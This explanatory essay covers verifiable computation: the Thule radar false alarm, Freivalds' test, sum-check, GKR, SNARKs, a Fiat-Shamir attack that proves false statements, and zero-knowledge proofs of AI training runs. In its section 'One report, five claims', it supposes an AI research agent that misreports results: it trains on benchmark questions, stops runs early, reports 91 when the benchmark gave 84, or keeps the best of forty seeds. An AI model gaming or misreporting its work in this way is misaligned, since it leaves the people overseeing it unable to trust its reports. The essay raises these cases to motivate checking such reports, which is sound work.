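# Verifying that a computation ran as specified and judging whether it was the right computation

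## Two different questions about a computation

Verifiable computation is the part of computer science concerned with checking work done on someone else's machine. A party with a lot of computing power runs a program and hands over a result, and a party with much less power wants grounds for believing the result without rerunning the whole program. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have found ways to do this that require no trust in the machine or its owner, and more recently they have begun applying them to the training of AI models. All of these methods start from a statement of which computation was supposed to run. Whether that computation was sensible is a separate question, which software engineers faced well before AI. One of their standard illustrations is a false alarm from the Cold War.

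### The moon over Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of radars that the United States built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, had been in initial operation for only a few days when the moon rose into its beams on 5 October 1960. NORAD, the air defence headquarters in Colorado, received an alarm at level five, the highest level. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a once-secret history for the Air Defense Command, something crossed the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. No predictions of where missiles would land followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same account in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, and add that the bomber command also treated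 it as false.

Popular versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers ready on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the warning had a certainty of 99.9 percent, a figure that isn't in Ray's account, and notes that sources disagree about whether anyone panicked. McManus (1996), a technician who worked on the radars, writes in his memoir *BMEWS* that the doors of NORAD's mountain bunker were locked for hours. At least that detail looks wrong, since Ray places the command centre of the time in a windowless three-storey building on an air base.

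The cause is not in dispute. The new radars "worked up to every specification", in Time's phrase, and then "worked too well". In Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the summary does not mention the moon. Physicists already knew that the moon reflects radar. ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, notes that such an echo had counted as an achievement a few years earlier, and that the echoes were now strong enough to be a nuisance. The new radars had made them an operational problem.

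Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took this case to a congress of physicians against nuclear war in 1985. The Defense Department was then spending millions on program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that programs are correct, and was planning a missile shield that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved all such systems correct.

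Smith argued that before writing a program, designers form a model of the situation, which includes some objects and properties but must ignore most things, or nobody could compute with it. In the terms of that model, they write a specification of the behaviour they want and a program that lays out the steps for producing it. A proof of correctness then shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. But the program and the specification are both formal descriptions based on the same model, so the proof establishes only that the two are compatible. It doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world. If the designers' model omits the moon, for example, the specification will omit it too, and the proof will still succeed. Smith thought that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world, and he wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness"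 with "relative consistency".

In a smaller example from Smith, the specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither factor should be 1. Even with that condition added, a program could still return −1 and −14. Smith still thought such proofs were worth having, because constructing one forces people to spell out their assumptions and exposes many bugs.

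McManus's memoir differs in part from Smith's account of the moonrise incident. Smith held that the program had worked in terms of its model and that the model was too simple. McManus writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts of the lunar echoes did not fit the system's model of a missile, but that there were so many echoes that they swamped the computers and sent thousands of warnings to NORAD. This is fairly consistent with the missing impact predictions in the official histories. If he is right, the model of a missile was good enough, and the bad assumption was about how much data the computers would have to handle. A proof would have exposed that assumption only if someone had thought to include the load in the specification, so Smith's point still holds, though the omission is a different one. As Smith acknowledged, the proof is hypothetical, because nobody had proved the 1960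 system correct.

Many people who work on software safety agree with him. The blogger egdaylight discusses his paper alongside a column by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concedes the same point more calmly, saying that proving a theorem about the real world means proving one about a mathematical model of it and then checking the model's predictions.

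The most thorough objection came from Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*. Ladkin thought Smith had generalised from the hard cases, and that some systems need no simplified model of their subject. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is about mathematics itself, so its specification can refer directly to its subject, and a proof can show that the program does what its users intended. If the hardware is unreliable, one can still prove the weaker statement "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". Ladkin also borrowed an argument from Bishop Berkeley, who had objected that if people perceive only ideas of things, they can never tell whether the ideas resemble the things. Similarly, anyone who can judge that a model has left out the moon must have some access to the world apart from the model, and could in principle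 have included the moon in the specification.

That seems right, though it depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle". The people at Thule got the relevant access to the world only at moonrise, when the system was already switched on. Ladkin accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely that a missile warning system, or a machine that doses patients with drugs, matches what its users want, and he agrees that requirements are the weak point. Smith's factoring program is entirely mathematical, and its specification was still wrong. A mathematical subject removes the gap between model and world, but leaves the gap between what somebody wanted and what they wrote down. That remaining gap is tiny for greatest common divisors, where everyone agrees on the definition, and may be very large for a word like "honest".

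### Verification, validation and what a proof is about

Engineers distinguish these questions as verification and validation. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed the question "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation, as worded in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, reproduces an explanation he drafted for NASA in the 1990s, where he wrote that verification helps to establish quality but "will not ensure that the system is useful". Some standards, however, define validation as checking software against its specified requirements, which Boehm's definitions class as verification.

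Boehm's division applies to delegated computation with little change. A specification states explicitly what to compute: the program, the inputs, any objective, and any random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's seemingly random choices). Verification means checking a result, a program or a run against a specification that the checker takes as given. Validation means judging whether the specification itself serves its intended purpose.

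Verification by proof involves a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker verifier. The prover does the computation and then argues that the result is correct. The verifier checks that argument with much less work than redoing the computation. Factoring shows roughly how this is possible. Finding the factors of a very large number can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication. Most computations don't come with such an easy check, but researchers have found ways to construct one.

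Write C for the program, x for everything that goes into it and y for the result. The prover's claim is then

y = C(x).

A proof system for claims of this form needs two guarantees. Completeness means that when the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most some small, stated probability, whatever the prover tries. If that probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, a cheating prover succeeds at most about once in a trillion attempts. Some systems guarantee soundness against any prover, while others guarantee it only against provers with realistic computing power.

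For an AI training run, x includes the training data, which may be far too large for the verifier to hold or too sensitive for the prover to show. The prover can instead publish a commitment in advance, which is a short cryptographic value computed from the data, code or weights. The commitment does not reveal the contents, and the prover cannot later substitute different contents undetected unless it breaks the cryptography. The verifier can then check claims about the committed data, but the commitment is not evidence that the data are good.

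Now let G be the purpose: to warn of attacks and only of attacks, say, or to produce an honest model. The second question is whether

C and x serve G.

The goal G does not appear in the equation y = C(x). Whether the equation is true depends only on the program, the input and the output, and the verifier's decision depends only on those, the prover's messages and some coin flips. Changing G alone therefore does not change the decision. If one customer wants a model that tells the truth, another wants a model that lies convincingly, and both order the same training run, the same proof will verify the run for both, but at most one of them has ordered the right run. If the computers at Thule had been able to attach a proof of correct execution to each warning, NORAD would still have received false alarms, each with a valid proof.

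The proof is still relevant to G. Someone with good reason to think that running C on x would serve the purpose still needs to know that C actually ran, and not some less demanding or more harmful computation. The proof establishes this, but the reason for wanting C has to come from elsewhere.

### One report, five claims

Take an imaginary but ordinary case. An AI research agent, meaning an AI system that designs and runs experiments by itself, reports that a new fine-tuning recipe makes models more honest. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already exists.) Its evidence is that model M, which it trained with code C on data D with random seed s, scored 91 on benchmark B. Anyone who accepts the report accepts at least five things:

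1. The training run followed the declared code, data and seed, so that M = C(D, s).
2. The score is what the benchmark returned for that model, so that B(M) = 91.
3. Benchmark B measures honesty.
4. The objective written into C, together with the data D, teaches honesty and not something that resembles it.
5. The recipe is better than the alternatives.

Only the two equations are claims about execution. They are worth checking because they can be false in many ways. The agent might have put the benchmark's questions into the training data, stopped the run early to save money, or reported 91 when the benchmark returned 84. The problem is worse when an agent produces such reports faster than people can rerun the experiments. Proof techniques apply directly to these claims, from the sum-check protocol (a way of confirming an enormous sum with a few random questions) to the general theorems on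 delegated computation that grew out of it. However, the specification must be complete. For the score, it must include the benchmark's questions, the rule for marking answers and the settings under which the model produced them. If another AI model marks the answers, the specification must also include that model's weights.

The rest of the report can be wrong even if both equations are true. Suppose B counts correct answers to factual questions. A model that had simply learned more facts would score higher, but might be no more likely to admit a mistake. Or suppose the training objective rewards answers that human raters find honest. The model might learn a candid manner that raters like and remain just as likely to mislead. The comparison with other recipes has a further problem because it depends on runs outside the declared one. If the agent tried forty seeds and reported the best, M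 = C(D, s) and B(M) = 91 would both still be true. Proofs for rival recipes would help, since their scores are also claims about execution, but somebody still has to decide which rivals to include and how much effort to put into tuning them.

The thesis is that the hard claims in AI development are about whether the benchmark, the objective, the data or the design was the right one. If so, proofs of execution do not establish them. Even a perfect proof system that required no compute would show only that the computation ran as specified.

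The opposing view is that the line between the two questions can move, because some of what people mean by "right" can be written down as a further condition and checked like any other computation. Smith's programmer did this by adding that neither factor may be 1. Checked execution may also make the remaining questions easier to investigate. A critic who knows that M came from C, D and s can examine the data and the benchmark without wondering whether the agent used them.

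The aftermath at Thule gives some support to both sides. Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computers. According to McManus, they made the receivers change frequency every second and a half whenever a moonrise was due. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, so the receiver had changed frequency by the time the echo arrived, whereas an echo from a missile within the radar's range came back in a few hundredths of a second. The design now accounted for the moon, and anyone could test whether the system ignored it. According to Ray, the next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used in maintenance, and later ones came from orbiting satellites, which required another modification in July 1961.

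## How a weak checker can confirm a stated computation

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a matrix product with much less computation than multiplying the matrices again. The more general methods reuse most of its ideas.

Suppose a prover sends an n × n matrix C and claims that it equals AB, where the verifier already has A and B. The verifier generates a random vector r by flipping a coin to set each of its n entries to 0 or 1. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong.

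The verifier saves work by computing A(Br), which equals (AB)r but doesn't require multiplying two matrices. Each trial computes three matrix-vector products, which take n² multiplications each, whereas the schoolbook method for computing AB takes n³. For n = 10,000, that is about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications per trial instead of 10¹².

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover sends C, which has 51 in place of the 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the verifier misses it. The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it exactly when the second random bit in r is 1.

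A similar argument covers the general case. If AB and C differ in row i and column j, then changing only the j-th coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i. The gap can't be zero for both values of the coin, so a trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Together they take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, less than a hundredth of what the schoolbook method needs.

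The verifier can also replace the coin flips with random numbers from a larger range. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and the entries of r are random integers from 0 to p − 1, a single trial misses an error with probability at most 1/p. The integers modulo a prime form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Most of the proof systems below work over finite fields.

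The test works only if the prover fixes C before learning r. A prover that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column. The verifier must also have A and B and know that the job was to multiply them in that order. If an engineer asked for AB but needed BA, the test will still confirm AB with the same one-in-a-million chance of error.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, handles a much wider class of problems than Freivalds' test, which handles only one operation. It checks the sum of a polynomial g in v variables over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are 2ᵛ such settings, so with 60 variables the sum has about 10¹⁸ terms. The prover adds up all the terms, and the verifier checks the total in 60 short rounds.

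Take

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃,

and suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. This sum has only eight terms, so anyone could add them by hand, but the steps are the same for a sum that nobody could.

1. The prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X, sums over the other two variables, and sends 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier can't yet tell whether this is the right polynomial, but it can check it against the claim. At X = 0 it equals 1 and at X = 1 it equals 11, which add up to 12. The verifier then picks a random number from the field, say 2, and works out that the polynomial equals 69 there. The prover now has to show that the four values of g(2, x₂, x₃) add up to 69.
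2. The prover leaves x₂ as the unknown and sends 34 + X. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial equals 37.
3. The prover sends 16 + 5X. The values 16 and 21 add up to 37. The verifier picks 6, where the polynomial equals 46.

With nothing left to sum, the original claim reduces to g(2, 3, 6) = 46. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) itself, gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, and accepts.

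Suppose the prover claims 13 instead. It can't send the true first polynomial, whose values add up to 12, so it might send 8X³ + 3X + 1, which passes the first check. But this polynomial agrees with the true one only at X = 0, and at the verifier's choice of X = 2 it equals 71, not 69. To justify 71, the prover might send 34 + 3X, which equals 43 at the next challenge, X = 3, where the true value is 37. To justify 43, it might send 16 + 11X, which equals 82 at X = 6. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46 and rejects.

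The verifier accepts a false sum only if, in some round, the prover's false polynomial and the true one agree at the verifier's random choice. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree in at most d places. Here x₁ appears with degree 3 and the other variables with degree 1, and the verifier rejects any message whose degree is too high. So the chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most (3 + 1 + 1)/|F|, or 5/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. This bound is about 5 percent for a field with 101 elements and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one with about 2⁶¹. The larger field only requires the verifier to do arithmetic on longer numbers.

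Suppose next that a programmer mistakenly put a minus sign in front of x₁x₃ when writing down g. The new polynomial's sum is 8. An honest prover claims 8 and sends 8X³ − 2X + 1, then 30 + X, then 16 + X. With the same challenges, the values to defend are 61, 33 and 22, and the last check is 16 − 12 + 18 = 22. Every check passes, so the verifier accepts 8. This is correct because 8 is the sum of the polynomial it was using, even though the intended polynomial sums to 12.

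The protocol does catch the slip if only the prover's copy of g contains it, because the verifier then compares 22 with its own 46 and rejects. Until that last step, the verifier's challenges are random numbers that don't depend on g, and it needs to know only g's degree in each variable. But it can't finish without a description of g that it trusts.

### Questions that can become sums

Many questions that don't look like sums can be rewritten as sums. One example is counting how many of the 2ⁿ assignments to a logical formula's n true-or-false variables make it true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes a polynomial when "a and b" is replaced with ab, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. This polynomial equals 1 on each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 on the rest, so its sum over all assignments is the count. The fastest known methods for computing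 this count take time that grows exponentially with n, but the verifier's time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

Adi Shamir extended this idea to prove the theorem

IP = PSPACE.

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince a randomised verifier that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time is time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions like which player can force a win in a long board game, whose answers seem to have no short certificate.

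It's fairly easy to show that PSPACE contains IP. A machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation between prover and verifier, one at a time, and find how often the best possible prover would succeed. The surprising result is that IP also contains all of PSPACE. Its proof depends on writing the computation as polynomials, which is why the equality can fail once the computation consults an oracle, a source of answers that nobody can look inside.

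The theorem has a serious drawback for someone who wants to delegate work, because it allows the honest prover unlimited computing power. That is unavoidable for very hard questions, but the protocols also need more than polynomial time from the prover for easy ones. A cloud company would have to do far more work to prove a routine calculation than to run it.

### From a sum to a whole circuit

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gave a protocol, known as GKR, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. They first presented it in 2008. The paper's subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", contrasts this prover with the all-powerful one that earlier work had named after Merlin.

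The prover and verifier first write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications over a finite field. They arrange it in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer d, so that each gate combines two values from the next layer down. For each layer i there is a polynomial Vᵢ that gives the value of a gate when one puts in the gate's label, written in binary. Like any polynomial, it also has values at points that aren't labels. The layers are related by

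Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, k, l) · (Vᵢ₊₁(k) + Vᵢ₊₁(l)) + multᵢ(z, k, l) · Vᵢ₊₁(k) · Vᵢ₊₁(l) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates k and l in layer i + 1. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. When z is the label of a gate, addᵢ(z, k, l) is 1 if that gate adds k and l, and 0 if it doesn't, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication.

The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, so sum-check applies to it. The prover starts with a claim about the output, which is a value of V₀. At the end of the sum-check, the verifier needs the value of V₁ at two random points. It can't compute these values itself, because that would mean running most of the circuit, so it asks the prover. This leaves the verifier with two claims to check about layer 1. If it checked them separately, the number of claims would double at each layer.

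GKR avoids this by drawing a line through the two points, which sit at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends a polynomial q(t) that is supposed to give the value of V₁ at every point of the line. The verifier reads both claimed values off q, picks a random t, and from then on checks only the value at that point. For example, if V₁ were 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂ and the points were (2, 4) and (3, 2), the correct q would be −6t² − 4t + 32, which gives 32 at t = 0 and 22 at t = 1. If either claimed value is false, q is the wrong polynomial and will very probably give a wrong value at a random t too.

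The parties repeat this layer by layer until the only remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier checks without the prover's help. For a circuit with S gates, depth d and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and the communication is d multiplied by a power of log S. Depth matters more than log S, which is only about 40 (in base 2) for a circuit with a trillion gates. A computation with many parallel steps takes little work to verify, but if each step has to wait for the previous one, d is nearly as large as S and the verifier saves no work.

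In GKR, the verifier needs the description of the computation to evaluate the wiring functions addᵢ and multᵢ at one random point per layer. If the circuit has a regular pattern that a small program can generate, the verifier can work from that program without reading the full circuit. In the general version of the theorem, the verifier asks the prover for the wiring values and a proof that they are correct. For an irregular circuit, the GKR verifier reads the whole circuit beforehand, which takes about as long as running it, and keeps a short summary. The summary works for only one run, because it depends on random challenges that the prover will have seen by the end. In each case, the verifier starts from a description, supplied by someone, of how the gates connect.

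### Proofs short enough to send

A different line of work started from the idea of a written proof that the verifier can check by reading only a small part. Running a circuit on an input produces a transcript of the value on every wire. The transcript is a proof that the output is right, but checking all of it takes as long as running the computation, and checking a few random lines would probably miss a single false one.

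The remedy is to write the transcript in a code that spreads any error out. Take the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), which differ in one place out of three. Read them as the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and write down the value of each at all eleven numbers modulo 11. The new lists differ in ten places out of eleven, so a single random look will probably tell them apart. Probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, apply much more elaborate versions of this to whole computations. According to Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, the verifier can make do with three randomly chosen bits of the encoded proof. (It would repeat the test to reduce the chance of error.)

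The encoded proof may be far longer than the transcript, so the verifier can't download it. The verifier also can't just ask the prover for the bits it wants, because a prover that knows the questions before fixing the proof can make up suitable answers. Revealing r too early in Freivalds' test causes the same problem.

In the early 1990s Joe Kilian solved this problem by making the prover commit to the encoded proof before the verifier chooses which places to read. The prover hashes the proof's blocks in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value is left, which it sends to the verifier. The hash function condenses data to a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. For a proof of 2⁴⁰ blocks, the prover can show that a block belongs to the committed proof by sending about 40 hashes along with it. A prover with enough computing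 power to break the hash function could still cheat, so computer scientists call Kilian's system an argument and reserve "proof" for systems like GKR that are sound against any prover.

Silvio Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. Since the verifier only chooses random places to check, the prover can choose them itself by applying a hash function to its own commitment. The result is a single short message that anyone can check later. This technique is named after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who introduced it in 1986 to make digital signatures. Modern descendants of Micali's construction, and of some others, are called SNARKs, for succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. Many are also zero-knowledge, meaning that a proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

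SNARKs usually prove that the prover knows some private data w for which C(x, w) = y. This is useful when w is a company's training data. The verifier's only description of the computation is a short digest of the circuit C, which someone must have computed from the full circuit in advance.

### What "almost any computation" covers

According to Walfish and Blumberg, these methods can verify all programs in an ordinary language such as C "whose running time can be statically bounded given the input size". With such a bound, a compiler can unroll the program into a circuit whose size isn't much larger than the number of steps. A program that might run forever has no such circuit, though one can still prove what it did in its first billion steps.

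How much the verifier must assume depends on the method.

| Method | What it covers | Honest prover's time | What soundness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's IP = PSPACE | Any question a computer can answer with polynomial memory | Possibly exponential | No unproved assumption |
| GKR | Circuits, with real savings when they are shallow | Polynomial | No unproved assumption |
| Kilian | Any time-bounded program, including one with private inputs | Polynomial | Nobody can find collisions in the hash function |
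| Micali | The same, in one message | Polynomial | The hash function behaves like a truly random one |
| Kalai, Raz and Ron Rothblum | Any deterministic polynomial-time program, in two messages | Polynomial | Strong security of certain encrypted-query or encrypted-computation schemes |

The last two rows show a gap that theorists have not closed. Fairly conventional cryptography is enough to make exchanges very short for deterministic programs. For programs with private inputs, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that there are barriers to basing equally short exchanges on any assumption that a successful attack could plainly refute. SNARKs in practice therefore depend on bolder assumptions, such as treating a real hash function as random.

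These results describe how the required work grows, and for a long time the amount of work was impractical. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that early PCP constructions would have taken thousands of years to run. Later systems were about a trillion times faster. For some very regular computations, a refinement of GKR reduced the prover's work to between 10 and 100 times that of running the computation. Almost all of this research assumes exact arithmetic over a finite field, although *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends GKR to circuits in which both parties round their numbers.

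None of these methods covers the choice of program. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2023) write in *State of the Art Report*, a survey of 128 papers on verified computation, that "the computation f is given". Walfish and Blumberg require the verifier to know the program, the output, and either the input or a fingerprint of it.

### The weakness in removing interaction

Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, write that nearly all SNARK-based systems rely on the Fiat–Shamir trick being safe with a real hash function. This safety isn't obvious, because a prover that knows r in advance can cheat in Freivalds' test. Under Fiat–Shamir, the prover computes the challenge itself, but only after fixing the commitment and the claim that go into the hash. If the resulting challenge would expose a false claim, the prover can change one of those inputs and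 try again. In the 101-element field above, where a false sum may survive up to 5 percent of the time, a prover that can retry in private might need only about twenty attempts. Practical systems use fields with at least 2¹²⁸ elements partly for this reason.

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that, with a large field, retrying is hopeless if the hash function is truly random. But a real hash function is a short public program, and cryptographers have known since around 2000 that they can design protocols that are secure with a random function and insecure with every real one. Those protocols were deliberately designed to fail, and most people assumed that ordinary ones were safe.

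In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) broke a standard non-interactive system that combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's private input. (This is Ron Rothblum, not the Guy Rothblum of GKR.) The attack works because the system accepts general circuits, including ones that compute the system's own hash function. The attackers' circuit takes a digest of itself as private input and computes the challenge that a particular false claim will lead to. It then produces an output that differs from the claimed one, but the polynomials of the two outputs agree at that challenge. The prover can follow the rules from there, and the verifier accepts the false claim every time. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can build a new circuit for the new function.

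A stronger version of the attack takes nearly any circuit and any false output, and produces a second circuit that computes the same function, along with a proof of the false output that the verifier accepts. The verifier's description can therefore define the right function and still be unsafe, because security also depends on how the circuit is written. A client who accepts the prover's "optimised" version of a program is in a worse position than one who wrote the program, and testing the two versions against each other would show no difference.

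In Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but "still highly contrived", and he doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. Khovratovich and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by noting that circuits that compute the proof system's own hash function are common, because engineers often use one proof to check another. They also told Polyhedra, whose deployed system Expander used a protocol of this kind, and Polyhedra changed it. Schneier may well be right that no one will use the attack to steal soon, but the old argument that such failures happen only in protocols built to fail no longer holds.

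The simplest repair is to make sure the circuit can't compute the hash function, either by limiting the circuit's depth or by using a deeper hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest this but don't know whether it is enough. Searching the circuit for a copy of the hash function isn't enough, because a general-purpose circuit can read one in as data and run it. Arnon and Yogev think limits on circuits are impractical because engineers want simple hash functions and proof systems that can handle large programs.

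Arnon and Yogev propose making the prover solve a puzzle, derived from its messages so far, before it can compute a challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit could do, so the circuit can't predict the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. Arnon and Yogev prove that this is secure in a model where everyone, including the circuit, can query the same random function, and where the known attacks on ordinary Fiat–Shamir still work. Their theorem covers protocols with three messages, while GKR has many rounds, and they acknowledge that an attack could exploit features of a real hash function that the model leaves out.

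Other theorists have built hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir provably sound under standard assumptions, though mostly for deterministic computations and with high overhead. The ordinary version is still widely used, and *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) is a draft of a common specification for it. The attack does not affect the interactive protocols themselves, so a verifier that can stay online and choose its own random challenges after the prover has committed can run GKR with its original guarantee.

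## Proving that a model was trained or run as declared

To apply these methods to AI training, a trainer first has to describe the run as a computation with exactly one right answer. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in many small updates. At each update the program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model does on them, and changes the weights so that it does slightly better. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write an update as

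(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ),

where θᵢ stands for the weights before the update, dᵢ for the batch and f for the program. The remaining input, sᵢ, is the optimizer state. The optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, and most optimizers keep running averages of earlier changes. Two models with identical weights can therefore respond differently to the same batch.

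### What the trainer has to fix

Besides the code for f, the trainer has to fix the initial weights and optimizer state, the order of the data, and the seeds for every random choice. Changing any of these gives a different model, but often one that performs about as well, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the change. The initial weights need particular care in fine-tuning because they come from an existing model. If that model was already trained on the test questions, a correct record of the fine-tuning won't show it.

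Numerical precision causes more trouble, because an honest trainer could fail an exact check. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, round nearly every result, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish. The same program on the same machine can then produce slightly different weights on two runs.

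*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a scheme for checking the largest training runs. The scheme first forces operations to run in a fixed order, which slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through the model's attention layers, which takes 23 to 82 percent longer, with the largest increases for long texts. The trainer then publishes a single hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of one complete update. The specification lists every operation in every layer, the precision and rounding rule, how the machines exchange results, the batch size and the seeds.

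### Proofs of every update

A cryptographic proof of a training update has to cover three computations. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions, mostly by multiplying matrices, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum that the sum-check protocol can check. The backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, which takes more matrix products. Then the optimizer changes the weights. Some steps, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a table of correct pairs. The prover also commits to the weights and the intermediate values, and the weights at the end of one update have to match those at the start of the next.

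*zkDL* (2023) described itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, which proves full iterations of gradient descent, the standard training method. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed 882 seconds per iteration for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

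By 2026, provers could handle much larger models, but only for a less compute-intensive kind of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey from November, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured VeriLoRA, a system that proves single LoRA updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one update took 38 seconds to prove with a 64-token input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 253 seconds with a 2,048-token input. Proving took 5,000 and 11,100 times as long, respectively, as the update itself. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000. At 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, the proof took 327 seconds and needed more than 40 gigabytes of GPU memory.

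Checking VeriLoRA's proofs is slow too, taking 14 to 31 percent as long as generating them. Even with the developers' lower estimate of the slowdown, checking a proof takes more than a hundred times as long as the update itself. A verifier who had the weights and data could check the update faster by rerunning it. VeriLoRA is therefore useful mainly to a verifier who isn't allowed to see them, and it doesn't yet save the verifier work, which was the original appeal of verifiable computation.

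*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by folding the proofs of all the updates into one certificate, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per update, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it's hard to say whether this is faster than VeriLoRA. The certificate also covers the trainer's commitments about where the data came from and how much of each source the training used.

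Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so much time and memory. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use field elements of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the job fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through the layers one at a time. When the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time VeriLoRA took to commit to the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds, while the time it took to commit to the fixed weights stayed near 11.5 seconds. Software improvements don't always help. Xia and colleagues made four changes to another prover, zkLLM, but its total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed it down.

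Most of these proofs hide the weights and data but not the training method. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the method is often a trade secret, yet the public verification algorithm essentially contains it. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang try to avoid this by publishing only a hash of the specification.

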